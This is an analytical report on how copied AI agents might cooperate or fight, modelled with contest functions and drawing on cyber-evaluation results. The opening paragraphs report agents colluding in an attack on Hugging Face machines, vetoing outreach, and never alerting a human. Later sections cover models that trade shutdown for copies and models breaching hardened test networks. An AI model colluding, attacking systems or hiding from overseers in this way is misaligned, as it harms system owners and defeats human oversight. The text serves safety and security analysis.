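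Dissent was rare. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another continued but avoided actions that might disrupt Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked whether it could email a researcher to request access to data, a second agent vetoed the plan as manipulation, and the first complied. In the transcripts of about 1,300 agents, the investigators found three to six that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

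The incident shows that separately started copies can find one another and combine without being told to, so a developer that launches a thousand isolated agents cannot safely treat them as a thousand separate contenders. But the incident is weak evidence about loyalty, because the agents had little reason to compete. One agent's pass did not lower another's score, and a trick that worked for one would probably work for many. Selfish agents would also share information under those conditions. The incident would be stronger evidence about m₁ if only one agent could have passed.

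The sacrifices are closer to what Shulman predicted, but in most cases the agents seem to have given up little, and those with more to lose were more reluctant. Training may explain part of the behaviour, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that it gave a misleading account of agents like itself. Nearly all the agents ran on one model, so there was no comparison group of unrelated agents with the same problem.

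### Whom a model treats as itself

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) ask whether sacrifices like these show concern for other agents or only shared goals. The distinction matters because an agent that helps its copies only because they share a goal should stop helping when their goals diverge.

The experimenters placed three models in a simulated economy where each agent earns credits and pays 10 per round for its compute. An agent that cannot pay shuts down. They offered each model choices that affected both it and a second agent, and varied how they described the second agent. Two of the descriptions, "continuation" and "fork", differed only in the word used, since both referred to an exact duplicate with the same memory.

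GPT-5.6 Sol valued a credit for its continuation, its fork or an unrelated model with similar goals as highly as a credit for itself. It was often willing to shut down so that its continuation could earn 10,000 extra credits, but almost never willing to do so for a fork. GLM 5.3's behaviour was broadly similar. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every agent, copy or not, and would let itself be shut down to keep an unrelated model running. However, it was less protective of an agent that spent its spare credits on video games, and it favoured its own copies when the prompt described an evaluation repeated many times and scored by a model's average credits.

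For these models, being a copy was neither necessary nor sufficient for being on the same side. Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can alter the behaviour dramatically, so the results may not apply to real conflicts. Their method is easier to apply. An experimenter can test whether copies would remain on one side by giving them conflicting interests and seeing whether they still help each other.

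Developers may be able to influence whether copies form one side or many by choosing what they train a model to identify with. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares versions of a model that identify with different things, such as a single running instance, the model's weights (the learned numbers that all its copies share) or a goal. Each version tends to protect whatever it identifies with. Because many copies can share the same weights or goal, the paper predicts that versions which identify with either will accept being replaced by another copy, and that a version which identifies with its own instance will not.

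### Rules that decide who counts as a party

Law and contracts also affect the number of sides. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Salib and Goldstein imagine an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to improve a computer network, and ask whether the law should treat them as one agent or seventeen. The answer depends on whether the unit counted is the model, the instance or the goal.

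Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, show how much can depend on such a choice when the copies themselves behave identically. In their simulation, 16 providers plan routes for 8 customers. Each provider's planning skill is copied once, and 64 paid tasks compete for four compute slots. The simulation runs three times under different rules:

- Each copy is a new supplier, which owns its skill, takes on tasks and keeps the pay. The economy ends up with 40 participants.
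- The original provider owns the copied skill and licenses it out. A temporary worker without an account performs each task and then disappears, while the owner collects the pay. There are 24 participants.
- Each copy is a successor to the original. It inherits the original's commitments but not its money, and the whole family shares responsibility for each task, though only the member that does the work is paid. There are again 40 participants.

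All 64 tasks succeed under the rules of all three economies, with the same routes and completion times, so someone who watched only the computers could not tell the economies apart.

Gurney and Morstatter did not model incentives or conflict, but the n-side formula can be used to illustrate how the classification of copies could affect output. Suppose the providers shared 1,000 units of compute equally and fought over everything they produced, with m = 1. If copies were independent suppliers, there would be 32 contenders and an output of 31. Licensing them would reduce the contenders to 16 and raise output to 62.5, since the temporary workers would have no pay to fight for (derived here).

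It is harder to tell whether copies under the successor rule form one side or many. Members of a family compete for pay, which divides them, but they also share responsibility for unfinished work, which gives each a reason to help the others succeed. The simulation could not show which of these matters more, because every task succeeded and no copy had to answer for another's failure.

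## Estimating what extra copies add to the odds of winning

How much another hundred copies improve a side's chances depends on the contest success function, even if all the copies stay united. Most of the calculations so far use the ratio form, in which only relative effort matters, so copying by both sides cancels out. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares this with the logistic difference form, in which the difference in effort matters.

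### Ratios and differences

The table shows side 1's chance of winning when each copy contributes one unit of effort and side 1 has twice as many copies as side 2.

| Copies (side 1 / side 2) | Ratio form, m = 1 | Difference form, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1 | 67% | 52% |
| 20 / 10 | 67% | 73% |
| 200 / 100 | 67% | 99.995% |

Under the difference form, if side 1 has 20 copies and side 2 has 10, side 1 wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If both sides multiply their copies by ten, side 1's lead grows from 10 to 100 and it wins almost always. Copying by the same factor on both sides therefore raises the larger side's chance of winning under the difference form but doesn't change it under the ratio form.

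In the ratio form, luck multiplies each side's effort, so its effect grows with the size of the forces. The difference form follows if luck instead adds a random amount whose typical size is the same however large the forces are, so a big enough lead outweighs it.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit nearly ideal conditions, such as an open battlefield, full information and weapons that stay fully effective. He expected the difference form to suit conflicts with refuges and poor information, where a tired or distracted winner can't collect everything. Computer networks seem closer to the second case, since an intruder still has to find what is worth taking. But refuges only explain why a loser keeps something, not whether luck stays the same size as forces grow. If 10 units of effort are added to each side in the ratio form to represent its hiding places, an unarmed side facing 10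 attackers has a one-third chance of winning, yet a force of 200 still beats a force of 100 only 66% of the time (derived here).

Hirshleifer objected to the ratio form mainly because it rules out peace, since the smallest effort defeats an unarmed rival. Under the difference form, the first unit of effort improves the odds only slightly. In one of his examples, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side, so the first unit would raise a side's expected winnings by about as much as the effort spent. Neither side arms, and each expects to win 50. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the side that values it more spends about 66, and the other spends nothing and keeps a 6.7% chance of winning.

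Cheaper compute could end such a peace, because in the production model the total output of two equal sides stops growing at 2/k. If k is 0.002, two sides with 1,000 units of compute between them put all of it into production. With 10,000 units, they still produce only 1,000 units of goods and put 90% of their compute into fighting (derived here).

A contest over a fixed prize may have no stable pair of efforts under the difference form. Suppose k is 0.1 and the prize is worth 1,000 to both sides. Each side does best to spend 46 units more than its rival, so their efforts climb from 46 to 92 to 138 and so on. Once the rival spends about 944, outbidding it takes more effort than the prize is worth, and the best reply is to spend nothing. The rival can then cut back to 46, and the climb starts again (derived here). In equilibrium, at least one side has to choose its effort at random (a mixed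 strategy). The production model avoids this problem because a side that pulls ahead also bears more of the lost output.

### Copies as repeated attempts

Copies that attack a computer system often resemble repeated attempts at one lock more than soldiers in a line. If each copy succeeds with chance q and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

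With q = 1%, 100 copies succeed 63% of the time and 1,000 copies almost always.

Copies of one agent are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, because they share the same training and so the same blind spots. Some targets may be impossible for every copy. In every row of the table, a single copy has a 1% chance of succeeding against a random target, but the share of impossible targets varies (derived here).

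| Targets no copy can crack | Chance per copy on the rest | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Half | 2% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An evaluator can tell these rows apart only by attempting the same target repeatedly, not by trying each target once. Anyone who puts an average success rate and a million copies into the formula for independent attempts therefore assumes, without evidence, that the first row applies.

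The nearest evidence is in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Both options used the same total compute, so the comparison matches the choice facing a side with a fixed endowment of compute. On exam questions that models answered without tools, ten short runs raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks on a computer, the score rose only from 66% to 72%, and on software repair and research mathematics the gain was about 3 points.

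Newer models gained less from being split up, and a few did worse. The comparison didn't include cyberattacks, which probably resemble the computer tasks more than the exam. The software results also suggest that models have blind spots. When the experimenters told models that their repairs were wrong, 99% of the runs that still failed ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, while hardly any ran out of tokens. Separate copies start afresh, so they might find a different answer where a single run gets stuck, or they might all get stuck on the same one.

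It is hard to prove that a target is impossible to break into, because the chance of success may be above zero even if every attempt so far has failed. In September 2026, the security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that this OpenAI model had made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. For example, ten failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success chance of up to 26% per attempt, and at that rate at least one of ten more copies would probably break in (derived here).

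Extra attempts can also expose the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 4% chance of raising an alarm that ends the campaign. The chance of ever succeeding is then at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, however many copies the attacker runs (derived here). Better models may not remove this limit. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but it evaded detection in 52% of tests, compared with 51% for Sol.

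Shared weaknesses also affect the choice between the ratio and difference forms. Suppose each copy contributes one unit of effort plus normally distributed luck with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 units, and the side with the larger total wins. If each copy's luck is independent, good and bad luck partly cancel, so 20 copies beat 10 in 68% of contests and 200 beat 100 in 93%. If all the copies on a side have the same luck, nothing cancels, and the larger side wins 54% of the time at either scale (derived here). Scale therefore matters less for identical copies than for a varied team of the same size.

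### Lanchester's laws

Claims that many cheap agents would defeat a few good ones often rest on military analogies. The best-known formulas come from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who in 1916 described how two opposing forces reduce each other's numbers. Let A and B be the numbers of fighters on the two sides, and let α and β be the effectiveness of each fighter on those sides, respectively.

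If every fighter can fire at any enemy, a side loses fighters in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

The quantities αA² and βB² then fall at the same rate, 2αβAB, so whichever was larger at the start stays larger until the other side has nobody left. Under this rule, called the square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of its fighters times the square of their number.

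If fighters meet only in single combat, extra fighters have to wait their turn. On average, each duel removes β fighters from side 1 and α from side 2, up to a common factor, so αA − βB stays constant. This is the linear law, under which a side's strength is the effectiveness of its fighters times their number.

Suppose that side 2 has 100 fighters, each nine times as effective as one of side 1's. Side 1 needs more than 900 fighters to win under the linear law, but just over 300 under the square law. Under the square law, a side also gains by concentrating its forces. A force of 100 can defeat two groups of 70 equally effective fighters if it meets them one at a time, because 100² is more than 70² + 70².

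With a fixed amount of compute, a side that doubles the compute each copy uses can run half as many copies. It gains under the linear law if each copy becomes more than twice as effective, but under the square law only if each becomes more than four times as effective (derived here).

Hirshleifer points out that under both laws the stronger side always wins, which makes Lanchester's equations the limit of the ratio form as m becomes infinite. Real battles are less certain. Hirshleifer cites Dupuy's study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which extra forces helped most when the two sides were close to equal in strength. The greatest benefit came slightly away from exact equality, which Dupuy attributed to the greater effectiveness of German units.

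The laws' fit to computer attacks is uncertain because an attacking copy usually doesn't wear its target down. A hundred failed password guesses leave the system as secure as it was. One success may give every copy access at once, and one repair may shut them all out. The laws fit better where agents disable one another's machines, but even there an attacker may capture a machine and use it, which strengthens one side as well as weakening the other.

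Both laws also imply that enough weak fighters can always beat a strong force. The costs in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* suggest that this depends on the target. In July 2026, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, so one Opus run cost about as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50.

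On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, DeepSeek did worse on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest models. The extra copies would add nothing if all 71 DeepSeek runs stalled at the same step, but copies that shared their discoveries might get through if the runs stalled at different steps. AISI's averages do not show which happens.

### What more compute buys an attacker

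AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, also measures how an attacker's success changes with the compute it uses. AISI and Irregular each tested older and newer models on some of their private hacking tasks, with unusually large budgets of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, AISI gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work.

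AISI found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

A logarithm rises more and more slowly as its input grows. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 5.4 percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles. If the trend continued, reaching 50% would take about 660 million tokens, 13 times as many as reaching 30% (derived here).

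At some point an attacker does better to abandon an attempt than to prolong it. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when each attempt has a tiny token budget, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already made a fatal mistake. An attacker who can start new copies should stop each attempt near the budget where the cost per success is lowest, as long as the copies do not all make the same mistake.

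Older models levelled off sooner than newer ones. McFadyen and colleagues later found that all ten models they tested on 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, although they counted any gain of at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement. Three of the five models they compared on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found the same logarithmic pattern, with no plateau, in seven models on two simulated networks.

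Success may rise with the logarithm of compute as much because of the choice of tasks as because of the agents. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the compute an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. If a test contains equal numbers of one-hour, two-hour, four-hour and eight-hour tasks, success will therefore rise by equal steps as the budget doubles, even if every task has a sharp threshold (derived here). The Last Ones seems to have such a threshold, since no model AISI tested finished it with less than 30 million tokens. The average curve is a poor guide for an attacker with a single target, because the attacker's odds depend on that target's threshold.

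### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which represents a company that does sensitive research. The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network, while Zero Energy has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It has separate systems for office work, management and research, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software on each computer to block attacks (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

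In the test described by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the models started on a machine with access to the network but no account on it. They had to recover the scrambled password of the research system's main administrator, with no further instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

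Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a similar real company:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- No human or AI defender responded to the intrusion, although the automatic protection was running.
- A setup error in a router let the models pretend to be inside the network. They could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.
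- AISI had turned off one of Windows' own protections for stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation.

The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. The result is still strong evidence that a model can move through a hardened, unmonitored network on its own, but weaker evidence about getting in from outside, because the router error removed that stage.

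The outcome depended on which model the attacker had, and extra copies would have added little with any of the three. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so a second copy could at most have saved time. Nothing in Sol's record suggests that more copies would have helped.

### More compute or a better model

A forecast of the effects of copying should use gains from extra compute, but many reported gains come from better models. The table separates the two kinds of gain as far as AISI's tests allow.

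| What changed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, from 2.5 to 50 million tokens | Hacking tasks, strongest models of mid-2026 | Length of task solved 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to 14 |
| Model, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | Average progress rose from 16 to 22 of 32 steps |
| Model, from an earlier to a later version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Full solutions rose from 3 of 10 runs to 6 of 10 |
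| Model, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Full solutions rose from none to every completed run |
| Model, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Median cost fell from $429 to $168 |

The Opus comparison comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The later version's higher score, which AISI reported the following month, is not conclusive evidence that it is better than the earlier one. If the two versions were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in the later version's favour nearly one time in five (derived here). But the later version also solved a second network, which the earlier one never finished.

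Gains from extra compute are hard to separate completely from gains from better models, because newer models make better use of extra compute. When AISI gave models 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, its estimate of how fast the frontier was advancing rose by about 60%. A curve measured on last year's model will therefore probably understate how much a larger compute budget helps this year's model.

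In the conflict model, extra compute raises a side's effort G, while a better model raises the weight on that effort. If both sides can buy the better model, the gain cancels out under the ratio form but not under the difference form.

### Why these curves do not measure decisiveness

It is tempting to read m straight off AISI's results. The ratio form implies

ln(p₁/p₂) = m × ln(G₁/G₂)

so with the rival's effort constant, m is the slope of the attacker's log odds against the logarithm of its compute. In AISI's example, 25 times as many tokens raised the chance of success from 5% to 30%. The odds rose from 0.053 to 0.43, a factor of 8.1, and ln 8.1 / ln 25 gives m = 0.65 (derived here). That number would fit neatly into the standard model, but it would be a mistake to use it.

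The target in these tests is passive, with no opponent choosing an effort, so G₂ has no measured value. Nobody has checked what happens when both sides double their compute. The rise from 5% to 30% fits the difference form, or repeated attempts at a lock, equally well. AISI also did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms.

Averaging over many tasks also makes m look too small. Suppose each target is certain to fall once the attacker's compute passes a threshold, and the threshold differs between targets. A little extra compute can then decide the outcome for a target near its threshold, but the average success rate across all targets rises only gradually. In a fight over one valuable target, m could therefore be much higher than 0.65.

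Measuring m would require an experiment in which both sides act and both budgets vary. Two teams of agents could compete over a set of files on a network, one trying to take them and the other to keep them. Each team would get 10, 20, 40 or 80 million tokens, which makes 16 pairings. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price on Zero Energy, running 50 contests per pairing would cost roughly $140,000 in tokens for both teams (derived here).

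The pairings with the same budget ratio would distinguish the two formulas. Suppose the teams are evenly matched at equal budgets and 20 million tokens beat 10 million in 67% of contests. The ratio form then also predicts 67% for 80 million against 40 million, while the difference form predicts 94%. Fifty contests leave a margin of error of about 13 points around 67%, which is small enough to tell the two predictions apart. If the ratio form holds, the pairings with different budget ratios can be used to estimate m.

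The experimenters would also need to repeat the contest with each team's total budget fixed and divided among 1, 10 or 100 copies. Comparing teams of identical copies with teams drawn from several models would show how much shared blind spots lower the odds of winning. Attack and defence may respond differently to compute, so the experimenters should estimate a separate slope for each.

In April 2026 AISI said it planned simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. The attacker would then face a live opponent, but testers could estimate m only if they varied the defenders' compute as well as the attacker's.

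## Adding defence and secure property

Extra fighters matter less when there is less for them to take. Eckersley and Sandberg tied the safety of emulations to secure property in processor time, and their advice on whether to keep the technology secret depended on whether owners can secure the computers that run emulations. If they can, publishing the technology should make it safer. If computer insecurity is "deep and unavoidable", publishing may make it more dangerous, presumably because thieves would then have both the software and stolen machines to run it on. They tentatively favoured the view that computers can be secured, and recommended open research. They also preferred emulation to arrive early, while slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

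Both views have some support. Programmers have proved mathematically that a small operating-system core, a compiler and a program for secure web connections match their specifications. But a proof covers only what the specification describes, so verified programs can still have security flaws.

### What secure output changes

Suppose that each of n equal sides keeps the secure share, s, of its own output and competes for the rest of everyone's. Its expected income is then

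s(R − G) + p(1 − s)Y

With m = 1, one more unit of fighting raises a side's chance of winning by p(1 − p)/G, and the increase applies only to the insecure part of the pool. The side gives up one unit of output, of which it would have kept s for certain and could expect the fraction p of the remainder. At the best choice, gain and loss are equal:

p(1 − p)(1 − s)Y / G = s + p(1 − s)

If the sides are equal, p is 1/n and Y is n(R − G), and the fighting share works out as

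G/R = (1 − s)(n − 1)/n

The table applies this formula (derived here).

| Sides | Nothing secure | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 49.5% | 9.9% |

The fighting share stays below 1 − s however many sides join. When half of all output is secure, each side bears at least half of the output lost when it fights instead of producing, so adding rivals no longer brings its own loss close to zero. If two sides with 1,000 units in total split into a hundred, output falls by 490 units when nothing is secure but by only 49 when s is 0.9. This supports Hanson's view that property rights could serve much of the purpose of shared values among copies.

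The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much protection real societies provide. With two sides and m = 1, world military spending of 2.3% of GDP corresponds to a secure share of about 95% (derived here).

Secure property restores part of the link between compute and income. If side 1 has 600 units, side 2 has 400 and s is 0.5, each puts 125 units into fighting, and their expected incomes are 425 and 325. Each would expect 250 if nothing were secure, so both gain. A much poorer side may lose. With 100 units against 900, side 2 expects 216 when nothing is secure, but could earn only 100 if everything were (derived here). Agents with very little compute may therefore resist enforcement unless they get something in return.

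### When rivals can steal compute

Eckersley and Sandberg worried about theft of processor time, which the formula above treats as safe. Suppose that the winner of a contest between two equal sides also gains the use of some of the compute. Let q be the fraction of all compute at stake, multiplied by the number of periods for which the winner can use it. With m = 1, the fighting share becomes

(1 − s + q)/2

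up to a maximum of 1 (derived here). If 90% of output is secure and no compute is at stake, the share is 5%. If a tenth of all compute is at stake and the winner can use it for one period, the share doubles to 10%. If the winner can use it for 20 periods, q is 2, and both sides put everything into fighting.

Because q is a product, halving the time an intruder keeps a machine helps as much as halving the number of machines at risk. Owners can evict an intruder only if they notice it. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, models attacked a test version of the institute's own research platform. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of their activity, while a more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

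### What security costs

Defence also takes resources, and it counts as appropriation. If a society prevents all theft by using a fifth of its compute for guards, its fighting share is 20% even though nobody attacks.

Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate offensive weapons from fortifications, which only protect. They examine the possibility of an equilibrium in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and all property is secure. A simple example shows how fortifications could achieve this. A defender with 500 units of compute first spends H on fortifications, which a potential attacker can see. An attacker who then spends G takes the fraction θG/(H + θG) of the defender's output, where θ is the effectiveness of a unit of attack relative to a unit of fortification. The first unit of attack gains θ(500 − H)/H, so attacking does not pay if

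H ≥ θ(500 − H)

If θ is 0.1, 45 units of fortification deter every attack and the defender keeps the other 455. If θ is 1, deterrence requires 250 units, half of the defender's resources. If θ is 4, deterrence would require 400 units, and the defender does better to put 250 into fortification and accept some losses. The attacker then uses 62.5 units to attack and takes half of the 250 units of goods the defender makes (derived here).

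Making attack more effective can also reduce waste. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence has a large advantage. They are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires many weapons and any wars are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker and to consume fewer resources. The fortification example shows a weaker version of this pattern. Attack and defence together use 313 units when θ is 4, but 273 when θ is 100 (derived here).

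### When defenders outspend attackers

Fortifications cannot deter every attack if both sides choose their efforts at the same time. A defender that expected no attack would put no effort into defence, and even the smallest attack would then capture all the output at stake. *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025) analyses simultaneous choice in a model where only the defender's output is at stake and the attacker keeps whatever it produces.

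Let E be the defender's endowment, x the effort of each side and c what a unit of effort costs, with A for the attacker and D for the defender. The chance of winning follows the ratio form with m = 1. The two first-order conditions are

x_D(E − c_D x_D) / (x_A + x_D)² = c_A

x_A E = c_D x_D(2x_A + x_D)

The table solves them for two sides with 500 units each (derived here).

| Cost of effort | Defender spends | Attacker spends | Attacker's chance | Defender's income |
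|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack costs a quarter as much as defence | 189 | 74 | 61% | 121 |
| Equal | 138 | 85 | 38% | 224 |
| Defence costs a quarter as much as attack | 73 | 61 | 17% | 354 |

With equal costs, the fighting share is 22% instead of the 50% in the standard model, mainly because only one side's output is at stake. The defender uses more compute for fighting than the attacker in every row, and the general solution shows that this holds at any cost ratio. Diverting compute from production is a smaller sacrifice for the defender because it might have lost the output anyway, whereas the attacker's output was safe.

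Chowdhury and Topolyan compare efforts instead of spending, and report that the defender makes more effort only if its unit cost is below three quarters of the attacker's. That threshold relies on a formula for the attacker's effort that does not satisfy their own first-order conditions. With equal costs, the formula gives an effort of 155, while the conditions give 85. At 155, the attacker's last unit of effort would win only 0.58 units of goods. Solving the conditions again gives a threshold of twice the attacker's cost (derived here), so the defender makes the greater effort in more cases than the paper states.

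An attacker with a small endowment puts all of it into attacking. With equal costs, this happens if it has less than about 17% of the defender's endowment, or 85 units against 500. For example, an attacker with 50 units would earn 50 by working, but can expect to take 116 by attacking with all of them, even though the defender spends 116 on protection. Chowdhury and Topolyan cite the criminal hacking groups Conti and DarkSide as examples of attackers that produce nothing else.

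Above 85 units, the attacker puts any extra compute into work, so doubling its endowment from 500 to 1,000 units would leave the attack unchanged. Anyone who predicts that more copies will mean more attacks has to explain why the extra copies could not earn more by working.

Chowdhury and Topolyan also apply their model to the war in Ukraine. In 2024 Ukraine spent 34% of its GDP on its military and Russia spent 7.1%, which they interpret as greater effort by the defender. But Russia spent more in dollars, $149 billion to Ukraine's $64.7 billion. The model predicts how much each side spends, not the share of its GDP, so the dollar figures fit it poorly unless foreign aid or cheaper defence made up the difference.

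### How the balance changes as both sides grow

In these models, making attack and defence cheaper by the same factor leaves the odds unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growing investment by both sides often favours attack at first and defence later. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the Michelle Garfinkel who wrote about group formation.)

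One of their examples is a border with ten points where an army could cross. Suppose an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and each side can fit at most one unit of troops at each point. If each side has two units, the defender spreads its troops evenly and has 0.2 at each point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, and the equivalent of 1.2 units gets through. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 at each point and nothing gets through.

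Software flaws follow a similar pattern. Suppose that a system has N flaws, and that the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each at random. The attacker can use only those the defender has missed, which on average number

A × (N − D)/N

With 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 usable ones if each side finds 10, and 25 if each finds 50. The number falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and to zero if both find all 100.

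Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern: (1) a defender that fully covers a point is safe there, (2) enough investment lets the defender cover every point, (3) with less investment, the attacker can find gaps, and (4) the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more points. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors miss and cannot form a solid wall around a ship. If each interceptor has an even chance of stopping a missile, about five of ten missiles get through ten interceptors, and about fifty of a hundred get through a hundred.

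If both sides can copy agents, they can move quickly along the curve for software flaws. Copying then helps attackers until each side has found half of the flaws, and helps defenders afterwards, whereas under the ratio form its effects cancel out. Finding every flaw could also take a smaller share of a defender's compute over time. If it takes 100 units, that is 20% of a defender's 500 units, but 2% of the 5,000 units the defender could buy once compute is ten times cheaper (derived here). This saving disappears if the amount of software, and the number of flaws in it, grows just as fast.

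Shared blind spots help the defender here. If both sides run copies of the same model and find the same ten flaws, the attacker has no usable flaws instead of nine. An attacker with a better or different model may still find flaws that the defender's copies miss.

The argument for eventual safety assumes that the number of flaws is finite and that developers do not add new ones faster than defenders find them. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) disputes the first assumption, finding no reason to doubt that undiscovered flaws are practically unlimited. It recommends distributing repairs quickly and building systems that can withstand intrusions. If flaws are unlimited and each side finds them at random, defenders rarely find the same flaws as attackers, and defence never catches up. But if both sides find the easiest flaws first, a defender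 that searches further than any attacker can find every flaw the attackers could, even though endless harder ones remain (derived here). The order in which copies search may therefore matter more than the total number of flaws.

### Who gains from defending

Defenders who can copy agents may still search less than attackers if they earn less from what they find. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, studied smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They built a system that lets a language model write attacks and test them on a simulated copy of the blockchain. In 432 runs on 36 previously attacked contracts, it produced working attacks worth up to $9.33 million in total, for about $335 in model fees.

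They then modelled a race in which attackers and defenders have the same tools. Each scan costs $3, one contract in a thousand has a flaw, and each side has an even chance of finding it first. An attacker takes the contract's full value V, while a defender receives a reward of 10% of V. Their expected profits per scan are

attacker: 0.001 × V/2 − 3

defender: 0.001 × 0.1V/2 − 3

The attacker breaks even when a vulnerable contract is worth $6,000, but the defender breaks even only when it is worth $60,000. Gervais and Zhou warn that attackers could come to dominate unless rewards approach the full value of the exploit or defence becomes ten times cheaper.

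The gap comes entirely from the assumed reward, which applies to outsiders who search for flaws in other people's contracts. An owner who repairs a flaw saves the full value and so breaks even at $6,000, as the attacker does. An owner who scans before publishing the contract doesn't have to race anyone, and breaks even at $3,000 if the scan reliably finds the flaw (derived here). Cheaper scans lower the thresholds for both sides in proportion. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025) quotes an average cost of $1.22 per contract from a later experiment, which would lower the two original thresholds to $2,440 and $24,400.

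Defenders who scan continuously, or before release, could also do much better than those who wait for a warning. For 19 of the attacks, Gervais and Zhou could measure how long the contract had been exposed. If the scan began as soon as the flaw appeared, the system had an 85% to 89% chance of producing a working attack before the real one ended. If the scan began a week later, the chance was between 6% and 21%.

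Anthropic found that the simulated revenue from such attacks roughly doubled every 1.3 months over a year. This is strong evidence that models became better at attacking, but it doesn't show that the balance shifted towards attack, because the test used old contracts that nobody was defending with the same models.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. Suppose instead that the defender finds flaws but repairs only a fraction r of them before an attacker can use them. If each side finds x of the N flaws, the attacker has x(1 − rx/N) usable ones. When r is below one half, this number rises until both sides have found every flaw, so more searching never starts to favour defence (derived here).

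The best public figures on repair come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. The table compares two sets of counts. The earlier set, in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), comes from Anthropic's public record. The later set is from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

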